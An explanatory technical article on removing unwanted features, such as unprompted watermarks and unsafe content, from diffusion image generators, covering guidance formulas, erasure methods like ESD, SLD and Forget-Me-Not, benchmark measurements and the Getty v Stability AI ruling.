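# Erasing Concepts That Have No Prompt Name from Image Generators

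## How image generators follow prompts, and what it means for a feature to lack a name

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a short written description, called the prompt. Concept erasure changes such a model after training so that it stops producing one kind of content, such as nudity or the style of a living painter, while still producing everything else. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights anyone can download and alter. Filtering pictures after generation offers little protection for these models, because a user can delete the filter. Retraining on cleaned data takes a lot of computation and does not fully remove the unwanted content. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts,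 the model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

Most erasers identify their target by a word, but some unwanted features cannot be specified by a word, and others appear unprompted. *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "implicit concept" for a visual feature that a model generates although the prompt does not mention it. In the paper's tests, 11% of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images checked for watermarks had them. Unsafe content appeared in 39% of the images generated from a separate set of prompts, which other researchers had collected because they tend to produce it. The way a generator uses the words in a prompt helps explain why a word can fail to specify a feature.

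### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An encoder compresses an image $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z$, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. A 512 by 512 pixel image has a latent with 64 by 64 positions and four numbers at each. Generation happens entirely on this grid, and the decoder runs once at the end.

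Training mixes the latent with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$$

At small $t$ the noise is faint, and at large $t$ almost nothing else is left. A neural network, the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the time step $t$ and an encoded caption $c$, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

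$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, runs the denoiser, takes away part of the noise it predicts, and repeats this for a few dozen steps.

The loss does not measure whether the caption describes the picture completely. Suppose a tenth of the furniture photographs in the training data carry a stock agency's mark, but their captions mention only the furniture. A denoiser that sometimes draws the mark on furniture then has a lower loss than one that never does.

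The caption acts on the picture through cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, 77 of them in Stable Diffusion, with 768 numbers each. Inside the denoiser every position of the image produces a query $Q$, and every text vector produces a key $K$ and a value $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax gives each image position a set of weights over the words, and the position receives the sum of the words' value vectors, scaled by those weights. Plotting one word's weights as a heat map over the picture shows where that word had its effect.

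Self-attention layers use the same formula, but the keys and values, like the queries, come from the image, so regions of the picture exchange information without using the text. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar images of a car, one generated from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Self-attention contributed to the car in both images, while cross-attention contributed only when the prompt included the word. A feature can therefore enter a picture by at least one route that does not pass through the prompt.

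### The empty prompt, guidance and negative prompts

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, added a small change to training: with some fixed probability, drop the caption and put a null token in its place. The same network then also learns to denoise without a description. Its output for an empty prompt, written $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, is the unconditional prediction. At each sampling step the program runs the denoiser with the prompt and without it, and combines the two results (the time step drops out of the notation here):

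$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + (1+w)\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$$

The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and a positive guidance strength $w$ amplifies it. The justification is Bayes' rule, which makes $p(c|z)$ proportional to $p(z|c)/p(z)$. If both predictions were exact, the bracket would point, up to a scale factor, along the gradient of $\log p(c|z)$, and guidance would push the picture towards latents that fit the prompt better. Ho and Salimans warn that for a real network the difference need not be the gradient of any classifier. In the second form of the formula, any trace of a watermark that is the same in both predictions cancels inside the bracket, so it comes through at ordinary strength whatever the value of $w$.

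A negative prompt is text that sampling is steered away from. It takes the place of the empty prompt in the formula:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p_+) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p_-)$$

A negative prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model can leave the prompt out. Newer flow-matching generators predict a velocity instead of the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts, and *VSF* (2025) gives the same two formulas in terms of velocity.

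In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how the subtraction removes an object by following the attention maps through 30 sampling steps. Attention for "glasses" settled on the woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was the negative prompt. The positive and negative predictions are combined only at the subtraction, so the negative one cannot place glasses on a face until the positive one has begun to form the face. From then on, in Ban and colleagues' account, the negative prediction contains the object in the same place as the positive one, and the two cancel. When attention arrived late, the object stayed in the picture. Using "glasses" as a negative prompt during only the first three steps even put glasses into a picture that would otherwise have had none. If this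 account is right, a negative prompt works only when its text leads the denoiser to predict the unwanted feature in the right place.

### Erasure by prompt

Gandikota and colleagues used similar arithmetic to change the weights themselves. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from a rule for how often the erased model should produce an image $x$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{p(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

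Here $p$ is the original model, $c$ the concept and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure, so an image becomes rarer the more strongly it shows $c$. Bayes' rule and a gradient turn this into a training target for the denoiser:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon(x_t,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon(x_t,t)]$$

A frozen copy of the original model supplies both predictions on the right, and a second copy learns to match the result over 1,000 updates, with no outside images. For a painter's style, Gandikota and colleagues trained only the cross-attention weights. For nudity, they trained the other weights, so that the removal would also hold when the prompt does not mention it. In the ratio, $p(c|x)$ could stand for any property of an image, but in the training target $c$ is a text, such as "nudity", that passes through the text encoder. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*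 (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) stresses this limitation. If the text does not move the prediction towards the unwanted feature, the term in brackets points in a different direction and the training does not erase that feature.

### Forget sets, retain sets and two scores

An eraser needs a forget set, which contains examples of what to remove, and researchers need a retain set to check what should survive. In much current work, both sets consist of prompts. To erase Van Gogh's style, *TILDE* (2026) trains on 50 prompts such as "a painting in the style of Van Gogh", tests on another 50, and uses 200 prompts for subjects in other styles to check whether the model can still generate them. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) defines its erase set as every prompt that contains the concept or a composition of it, so erasing "car" must also erase "small red car". All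 other prompts belong to its preserve set.

For a feature that no prompt calls up, the forget set must consist of images that show the feature, with or without captions. The retain set can hold images or prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay unchanged. Without a prompt that names the target, it is no longer possible to generate as many examples as needed. The target is also harder to isolate, because each image shows everything else in the frame too. Li and colleagues give the example of a picture generated for "a photo of church", which also contains trees. They found that this extra content interferes with erasure unless the method first filters it out.

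Two numbers recur in the results. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of reference images. An image classifier called Inception converts every picture into 2,048 numbers. Each of the two sets then has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with $r$ for reference and $g$ for generated:

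$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2})^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. Heusel and colleagues found that FID rises steadily as more blur or black rectangles are added to images, so it does respond to defects added on purpose.

FID is a poor guide to the quality of single pictures, though. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) shows that on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with COCO photographs as the reference, more sampling steps improve a learned quality score but also raise FID, which is worse when higher. About two thirds of that increase lay along one direction in the feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. An eraser that made compositions simpler could therefore raise FID without spoiling any picture. FID also depends on the reference set. Liu and colleagues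 use reference images without watermarks, so removing watermarks lowers FID even if the rest of the picture gets no better.

The implicit concept ratio (ICR), also from Liu and colleagues, is the fraction of generated images in which a detector finds the implicit concept. The 11% for watermarks is an ICR. Detector errors affect the ratio, and it needs to be reported with a measure of image quality, because a model that produced only blank images would score zero.

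### Whether prompts mention it, and how the eraser gets its target

A feature can be called nameless in two senses. Users may not mention it in their prompts, or whoever removes it may have to specify it with pictures because words are inadequate. A feature that appears in an image without being mentioned in the prompt is an implicit concept. A target specified by example images is an image-defined concept, whether or not a word for it exists. A feature can be one without being the other.

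Nudity is implicit when it appears in response to an innocent prompt, even though the model also responds to a word for it. Li and colleagues show prompts in which "rhodesian" or "birth" triggers explicit images. Stable Diffusion also responds to the word "nudity", and Gandikota and colleagues used that word to reduce nudity in images whose prompts never mentioned it. But when Li and colleagues gave the same method longer and longer lists of words, the gains in erasure soon levelled off and FID got worse. Li and colleagues' own method specifies the target with both the word and images that the model generated from it.

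Image generators have a word for watermarks, but using it in a prompt has little effect on whether one appears. Across 1,000 samples, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between asking for a watermark and getting one, so requests went with slightly fewer watermarks. Their reported p-value of 0.21 is oddly high, since a correlation of that size over 1,000 independent samples would normally give about 0.01, but the correlation is tiny whichever p-value is right. In their example, the attention map for "watermark" also did not cover the place where the watermark was. A user can still type "watermark" into a concept eraser, but example pictures or the output of a watermark detector specify the target far better.

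Fine-tuning can create this kind of gap by teaching a model a feature that the captions never mention. Liu and colleagues took about 800 captioned Pokémon drawings, pasted QR codes onto a quarter of the training images and left the captions unchanged. After ordinary fine-tuning, their detector found codes in about three quarters of the generated images. "QR code" is a common English term, but no caption in the fine-tuning data linked it to the codes in the pictures. In a related experiment, they varied the share of watermarked training images, again without the word in any caption, and the share of watermarked outputs rose with it. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the original Stable Diffusion acquired its watermarks the same way. This is likely, but fine-tuning experiments cannot settle it.

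The face of someone who isn't famous has no word of its own, and neither does one exact hairstyle. A description such as "man with a short grey beard" fits thousands of other men, and an eraser that used it would erase them all. The face is also an implicit concept if it appears when the prompt mentions only a man at a bus stop. Engineers can create a word for the face by training a new token on a handful of photographs until prompts with the token produce that person. But the token gets its whole meaning from those photographs, so the target is still image-defined. As with the church and the trees, five pictures of the same man in the same kitchen specify the kitchen as well as the man.

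## Watermarks and unsafe images that nobody asked for, 2022 to 2023

Stable Diffusion became public in August 2022. Three months later, *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured how often it generates unsafe images from prompts written by real users. The paper's benchmark, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), has 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

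### Unsafe images from ordinary-looking prompts

The researchers collected the prompts by choosing 26 keywords that describe the seven categories and searching for each one on Lexica, a search engine for Stable Diffusion images that also stores each image's prompt. For each keyword, they took the prompts of the top 250 images and then removed duplicates. Lexica ranks images with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, so the prompts were selected by what their images looked like, regardless of their wording.

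The researchers ran every prompt ten times on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which gave about 47,000 images, and checked the images with two classifiers. Q16 detects many kinds of inappropriate content, and NudeNet detects nudity, though the researchers counted only exposed genitals. They classed an image as unsafe if either classifier flagged it. By that measure, 39% of the images were unsafe, ranging from 34% for harassment and for illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. Some prompts produced far more unsafe images than others, and someone who tried 25 of them could expect at least one to give almost only unsafe images.

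Perspective API, an automatic scorer of toxic language, rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, and a prompt's toxicity correlated only weakly with the share of unsafe images it produced. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that filtering prompts for bad words would not solve the problem. But a prompt can describe a wound or a nude in polite language, so prompts that were not rated toxic may still mention the unsafe content. I2P mixes prompts that clearly imply unsafe material with prompts that do not mention it at all, so only part of the 39% reflects implicit concepts in the strict sense.

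An ordinary user would also not see a rate of 39%, because the benchmark's prompts were chosen for having pictures that already matched a word like "violence". Q16 is strict enough to flag some harmless images, and Schramowski and colleagues put the false positive rate at roughly 9%. If the classifiers missed no unsafe images and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones, the true share would be about 33%.

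A smaller experiment in the same paper used short prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body", generating 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images were explicit nudes, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. Among the 100 training images that CLIP placed closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. The prompts didn't ask for nudity, but the generated images reflected how often nationality and nudity occurred together in the training data.

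### A remedy made of words

Schramowski and colleagues' remedy, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), changes the sampling and leaves the weights alone. It adds a third prediction to the usual two, made from a fixed text $S$ that lists unsafe things such as hate, nudity and blood:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + (1+w)\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) - \gamma], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$$

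The second bracket is the change that the unsafe list makes to the prediction, and SLD subtracts it. The factor $\mu$ has its own value for every number in the latent. It is zero except where the user's prompt seems to lead towards the unsafe text, which should leave the harmless parts of the picture unchanged. In the milder settings, the correction also starts only after several sampling steps, once the picture has a layout.

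SLD's strongest setting reduced the unsafe share from 39% to 9%, about the level of the false positives. An ordinary negative prompt with the same list reduced it to 18%. The strongest setting also raised FID from 14.43 to 18.76, although in a user study about 64% of judgements rated the SLD image at least as good as the original.

For unsafe content, then, words work fairly well even when the user's prompt doesn't contain them. Liu and colleagues found that watermarks behave differently.

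### One image in nine

Liu and colleagues took their test prompts from CC12M, a collection of web images with captions, and counted watermarks with a classifier from LAION, the organisation that assembled Stable Diffusion's training data. This gave the 11% watermark rate for version 1.5. Prompts about indoor furniture and portraits often produced watermarks.

The 11% figure is closer to a background rate than the I2P figure is, because the test captions came from photographs without watermarks and so were not chosen to bring watermarks out. Some of the 11% may still be false alarms. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on CC12M images without watermarks, the classifier still flagged 7.13% of its output. The flagged images could have watermarks left over from the original training, be clean pictures that the classifier misread, or be a mix of the two.

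### Getty Images v Stability AI

A stock agency's watermark usually contains its name, which may be a registered trade mark. Getty Images, which also licenses photographs through its subsidiary iStock, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped its claim that training the model infringed its copyright, because it had no evidence that the training happened in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its copyright claim about generated images, because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. It kept its claim that the model itself was an infringing copy of its photographs, and its claims over the watermarks in generated images.

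Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) in the High Court on 4 November 2025. According to Fairhurst (2025), in *Getty Images v Stability*, she first had to settle whether any user in the UK had seen a generated watermark, or whether the watermarks came only from contrived prompts that Getty had tried for the case. She found that there had been some real exposure.

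Getty then won a small part of its trade mark claim. Section 10(1) of the Trade Marks Act covers identical signs used for identical goods or services. According to Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), Getty's claim under this section succeeded for iStock watermarks from the version 1 models but failed for the Getty Images name and for version 2. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) mentions a single infringing instance of Getty's own watermark, which must fall under section 10(2), since that section also covers similar signs likely to confuse people. Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* explains that the judge rejected the claim under section 10(3), which protects a mark's reputation, and declined to rule on passing off. She called the infringement "historic and extremely limited".

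"Extremely limited" is consistent with the 11%, because Liu and colleagues counted any watermark that their classifier recognised, whatever name it contained and whether or not anyone could read it. The court looked for recognisable copies of two brands' watermarks, from particular versions of the model, with evidence of use in the UK. Its judgment confirms that watermarks appeared in real-world use, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

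The judge also considered who was responsible for the watermarks. Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports her view that Stability alone controlled whether they appeared, because it chose the training data and some of that data was watermarked. Liu and colleagues' proposed technical explanation is also that watermarks come from the training images and the user has no control over them.

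The copyright claim failed. The judge held that the model's weights are not an infringing copy because they do not store the original works, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). In a second ruling on 16 December 2025, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point but refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. She also noted that all versions of the relevant models had been retired by then. Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in late 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still referred to "the current appeal" on 23 November 2026, so the court had probably not ruled by then. The appeal does not concern the watermarks.

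### Pictures that show more than their captions

Liu and colleagues conjecture that Stable Diffusion learned its watermarks from images whose captions don't mention them. The High Court judgment describes a source of such images. Every picture on Getty's websites has a watermark, a translucent grey banner with the Getty Images or iStock name, and customers get a clean copy only when they buy a licence. Each picture's page also has a caption in an "alt text" tag. Stable Diffusion's training data came from programs that collected images and their captions from the web. A program that visits a Getty page collects the watermarked photograph with a caption written to describe its content.

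Liu and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 160,000 images from CC12M, half of them with watermarks and none with the word "watermark" in the caption. The share of generated images with watermarks rose from 11% to 30%. FID improved at the same time, so the model picked up the watermarks as it got better at imitating its new data. When the fine-tuning data had no watermarks, the share was 7%. *Silent Branding* (2025) found that logos also reappeared in generated images after training on pictures whose captions never mentioned them.

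These comparisons show that watermarks in the training images cause watermarks in the output, but they do not show that the captions matter, because none of the captions mentioned the watermark. Another run by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing that. It used the same half-and-half data but added the concept's name to the caption of each image in which the classifier had found a watermark. When the prompt did not ask for a watermark, the model then put one into 17% of its pictures, down from 30%. Naming the watermark in the captions had evidently led the model to associate it partly with that word rather than with pictures in general. The rate was still well above the 7% from clean data, so omission from the captions seems to be one cause but not the only one.

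The explanation also accounts for why the word "watermark" is so little use afterwards. A generator can learn what the word refers to only if it appears more often with marked pictures than with clean ones. If it appears in one caption in ten thousand in both groups, the same share of pictures is marked whether or not the caption contains the word, and a model that fitted the data perfectly would draw watermarks equally often whether or not the prompt asked for them.

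Unsafe content is a milder case, because some web captions for nudes presumably contain "nude", which would let the model link the word to the images. Other captions may contain only "japanese" or the name of a painter. The model can then learn to generate nudes from those words too, even for users who don't want them.

### Asking for a watermark

Two of Liu and colleagues' examples illustrate the correlation of −0.08 between asking for a watermark and getting one. A prompt for a kitten on a pink blanket ends with the word "watermark", but the picture has none. Another prompt describes a man throwing a fishing net and doesn't mention a watermark, but the picture has one.

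The printed p-value of 0.21 is too high for a correlation of −0.08 over 1,000 independent samples. It would fit a correlation of −0.04 with 1,000 samples, or −0.08 with about 250. The effective sample size could be that small if the 1,000 images came in batches from far fewer prompts, because the images would then not be fully independent. There may also be a misprint.

At a correlation of −0.08, whether the prompt had the word would account for less than 1% of the variation in whether a watermark appeared. Under any of these readings, the 95% confidence interval extends no higher than about +0.05, so if asking for a watermark does make one more likely, the effect is very small.

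The attention map that missed the watermark fits this result. Liu and colleagues took it from the last cross-attention layer and saw the same pattern with a negative prompt and with SLD. The map shows only one picture and one layer, so it is weaker evidence than the correlation. But on Ban and colleagues' account, a negative prompt that misses the watermark's location in this way would fail.

### Why dividing by a word changes nothing

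Gandikota and colleagues' Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), described in the previous section, aims at a model that produces an image $x$ in proportion to $p(x)/p(c|x)^\eta$. To see what this does to watermarks, take pictures of a single subject, say sofas, and let $W$ be the set of pictures with a watermark and $N$ the set without. The odds of a watermark after erasure are

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(W)}{p_{\text{new}}(N)} = \frac{\int_W p(x)\,p(c|x)^{-\eta}\,dx}{\int_N p(x)\,p(c|x)^{-\eta}\,dx}$$

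Here $p(c|x)$ is the probability that the text $c$, "watermark", belongs to the picture $x$, as far as the model can tell. If it has the same value $a$ for every picture in both sets, the factor $a^{-\eta}$ comes out of both integrals and cancels:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(W)}{p_{\text{new}}(N)} = \frac{p(W)}{p(N)} = \frac{0.11}{0.89} \approx 0.124$$

There is one watermarked picture for every eight clean ones both before and after the erasure. This ratio does not depend on the strength $\eta$, so increasing $\eta$ does not help.

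By Bayes' rule, $p(c|x)$ is the same on average in both sets exactly when watermarks are equally common with and without the word in the prompt. Liu and colleagues' correlation roughly measures whether watermarks are equally common, so it also tests the assumption behind the cancellation.

For a negative prompt, write its prediction as the unconditional prediction plus the difference that the text makes, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p_-) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + \delta$. The guidance formula becomes

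$$\tilde\epsilon = \big[(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p_+) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big] - w\,\delta$$

The bracket is ordinary guidance, which gave the original 11%. The negative prompt contributes only $-w\delta$. If the word makes no difference to the watermark, $\delta$ contains nothing specific to watermarks, so there is nothing useful to subtract.

Liu and colleagues ran the word-based methods on both kinds of content, with these results:

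| Method | Images with watermarks | Unsafe images on I2P |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 11.13% | 39% |
| ESD | 11.28% | 19% |
| Negative prompt | 11.13% | 16% |
| SLD, strong setting | 9.92% | 13% |

All three methods cut unsafe images by half or more, but the first two leave watermarks about as common as before. The watermark figure for the negative prompt exactly matches that of the unmodified model. This is probably a coincidence, since FID changed slightly, from 9.05 to 9.12, so the images were not the same.

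### What a weak link would change

Exact independence is an idealisation. Suppose instead that $p(c|x)$ equals $a$ for pictures with a watermark and $b$ for pictures without. The odds then change by a factor that depends on $\eta$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(W)}{p_{\text{new}}(N)} = \frac{p(W)}{p(N)}\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose the correlation is about +0.05, the most favourable value the data allow, and half of the test prompts contained the word. Watermarks would then appear in about 12.6% of the pictures whose prompts contained it and 9.4% of the others, which makes $a/b$ about 1.16. Erasure would lower the overall rate from 11% to 9.6% at $\eta = 1$, 7.3% at $\eta = 3$ and 2.7% at $\eta = 10$. In principle, strong erasure could therefore remove most watermarks even with a correlation this weak.

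But the exponent also applies to everything else the word is linked to. Suppose the model also connects "watermark" with visible lettering, and $p(c|x)$ is twice as high for pictures with a shop sign as for pictures without one. At $\eta = 10$, the odds of a shop sign fall by a factor of 1,024, while the odds of a watermark fall by a factor of about 4.5. An eraser with a weak link to its target therefore mostly removes other things. Errors in the network's estimate of $p(c|x)$ also grow with $\eta$, and when the true signal is this small, they may well be larger than the signal.

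SLD may be an example. It multiplies small differences between predictions by a large factor, which is 2,000 in the strong setting before the cap applies. It is the only method in the table with a visible effect on watermarks. The watermark rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, and FID rose from 9.05 to 9.87. A drop of that size could easily be due to chance in a test with a thousand images, but that would be unlikely with ten thousand.

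The correlation that Liu and colleagues measured is negative, so the formula predicts that erasure will make watermarks more common. With $r = -0.08$ and the same assumption about the prompts, watermarks appear in about 8.5% of pictures when the prompt included a request for one and 13.5% when it didn't. This makes $b/a$ about 1.33, and dividing by $p(c|x)$ raises the watermark rate to 14% at $\eta = 1$ and 23% at $\eta = 3$. ESD's measured rate of 11.28% is well below both, which suggests that the true correlation is closer to zero than −0.08, or that the trained network follows the formula only loosely.

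The division itself would work if a watermark detector replaced the word. Suppose the detector gives a probability of 0.95 to pictures with a watermark and 0.05 to pictures without. Dividing by that probability once, with $\eta = 1$, cuts the odds of a watermark by a factor of 19 and the rate from 11% to about 0.6%. Liu and colleagues' own method, Geom-Erasing, also relies on a detector to find the watermarks, but uses the results differently.

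## The first erasers that took example images, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024, three research groups built erasers that take example pictures of the unwanted content. Two of the methods change Stable Diffusion, and both link the pictures to a word, either an existing word or an invented one. The third changes older kinds of generators, which take no prompt.

### Learning a word from pictures

The invented words come from a technique for adding things to pictures. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) wanted to let people ask for a painting of their own cat or a photograph of their own teapot. Ordinary language was not precise enough for this. The researchers showed crowd workers four photographs of an object, asked them to describe it so that an artist could recreate it, and used the descriptions as prompts. The pictures had the object's main features but lost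 details such as the colour pattern on a teapot.

Their solution, textual inversion, uses the first stage of the text encoder, which looks up a vector for each word of the prompt in a table. Textual inversion adds an invented word $S_*$ to the table and searches for a vector $v$ with which prompts such as "A photo of $S_*$" reproduce three to five example pictures. The search minimises the usual training loss while every weight of the model stays frozen:

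$$v_* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y,v))\|^2$$

Here $y$ is a prompt containing $S_*$, and $c(y,v)$ is its encoding when $v$ is used as the vector for $S_*$. Gal and colleagues initialized $v$ with the vector of a rough description, such as "cat", and ran 5,000 optimization steps. Their example images varied in background and pose, which makes $v$ less likely to capture the setting as well.

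Because the model is frozen, the search can only find things the model can already draw, and those are the only things an eraser needs to remove.

### Suppressing the attention that a word receives

In *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) erase a concept in two steps. The first, textual inversion, learns a new word for the concept from example images. This step is optional, and they recommend it when the concept has no name or is hard to describe. The second step fine-tunes the denoiser so that the word, whether learned or ordinary, has less influence on the picture.

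Each update takes a random image from the forget set, adds noise to it and runs the denoiser once with a prompt that contains the word. The program then collects the attention weights from all the cross-attention layers and adds up the squares of the weights on the target word:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{p}\ \sum_{k=i}^{j} A_{pk}^2$$

$A_{pk}$ is the weight that image position $p$ gives to text vector $k$, and the target word occupies vectors $i$ to $j$. Each position's weights sum to one, so any attention the word loses goes to the rest of the prompt. Erasing some concepts took only 35 updates, or about 30 seconds.

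The forget-set images only provide realistic noisy inputs on which to measure attention, and the loss does not compare the output with any image. The loss can therefore reach zero while the feature still appears in the output, if the feature did not depend on attention to that word.

For nudity, the forget set was eight images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated from "a photo of naked". Four images generated from the same prompt after training were published. Two show clothed people, one shows a group of smiling women, and one shows a scene without people. Because the prompt included the word "naked", this test gives little information about nudity that appears unrequested.

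Zhang and colleagues tried training the whole denoiser and training only its cross-attention layers. Both could remove a concept, but training the whole denoiser damaged the model after fewer updates. For "broccoli", the model collapsed before it lost the concept.

Their main numerical results are Memorization Scores. They ran textual inversion on pictures of the concept, once with the original model and once with the erased one, and measured how similar each learned word was to the concept's ordinary name. The similarity fell from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh and from 0.943 to 0.848 for Elon Musk, but only from 0.877 to 0.808 for "horse". The score can't be calculated for a concept that has no ordinary name.

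The Memorization Score's relation to what the model draws is also unclear. In the workshop version of *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) added CLIP scores, which measure how well pictures match prompts. For "zebra", the Memorization Score fell from 0.972 to 0.899, but the CLIP score fell only from 0.312 to 0.310. Either the model still drew something very like a zebra after the erasure, or CLIP scores are too coarse to register the change.

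Learned words gave mixed results. When the target was easy to describe, a learned word preserved more of the original picture's poses and details than the ordinary word did. With "airplane", the ordinary word worked and the learned one failed, perhaps because suppressing attention to the learned word quickly damaged the model. Forget-Me-Not can accept a concept defined by images without a name, but these experiments mostly tested it on concepts that have ordinary names. These include all the benchmark concepts that Zhang and colleagues list, such as "Corgi", "apple" and "Van Gogh".

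The 2024 version also has a second loss, which does compare pictures. If the program sets the attention on "Elon Musk" to zero during sampling, the prompt "a photo of Elon Musk" produces another middle-aged man. (He is still a middle-aged man because the text encoder has already mixed some of the name's meaning into the vectors of the neighbouring words.) The altered picture is a rough counterpart image, although more than the target may have changed. Training adds noise to the original picture, estimates the clean picture from the denoiser's prediction, and penalises its distance from the counterpart $\tilde z$:

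$$L_{\text{vis}} = \|\hat z - \tilde z\|^2, \qquad \hat z = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\alpha_t}$$

This still depends on the word, because the counterpart comes from switching off attention to that word. If attention to "watermark" doesn't affect whether a watermark appears, switching it off will not produce a clean counterpart.

### Four photographs and a text encoder

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, left the denoiser alone and trained the text encoder. Their forget set has four real photographs. Each update pairs photographs with captions $y^*$ that name the concept, such as "a photo of a banana", and changes the encoder's weights $\phi$ to make the usual loss larger:

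$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_\phi(y^*))\|^2$$

This is textual inversion's loss with the sign reversed, so training makes the encoded caption less useful to the denoiser for reconstructing the photographs. The loss has no upper bound, so Fuchi and Takagi stop after four or five passes through the photographs. With two photographs per update, that is eight to ten updates, which take seven or eight seconds. The updates change the encoder's feed-forward layers and its last self-attention layer.

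They tested the method on ten ImageNet classes, generating 100 pictures for each from the prompt "a photo of a [class name]". A classifier recognised the class in 85% of pictures before erasure and 2.6% after. Golf balls were the most persistent, at 15%. The test prompt closely matches the training captions, so a paraphrase would have been a harder test.

Fuchi and Takagi show "church" as an example of failed erasure, yet the classifier found no churches in the 100 pictures it checked. Only the classifier's top answer counted, so it may have put some church-like buildings in another class. The failed examples may also have come from a different run.

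The erasure depends on the photographs. When Fuchi and Takagi replaced them with random noise, the Eiffel Tower remained clearly recognisable. With two photographs it still appeared, though it was harder to make out in some pictures. Four generated images worked about as well as four real ones, except that the prompt then produced a building of some kind rather than the different tower produced with real photographs. The user does not have to choose a replacement. "Snoopy" became a dog and "Grumpy Cat" an ordinary cat, presumably because a small change to the encoder moves a name to a nearby meaning.

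Erasing one concept can also damage nearby ones for the same reason. After Monet's style was erased, pictures in Van Gogh's style had an FID of 252 relative to the original model's pictures, compared with 49 to 232 for the three other erasers. Fuchi and Takagi object that the other methods have an advantage on this measure because they train on the original model's output. That is a fair point about the comparison, but it doesn't reduce the change in Van Gogh's style. Prompts about everyday scenes were barely affected, with FID going from 13.90 to 13.95.

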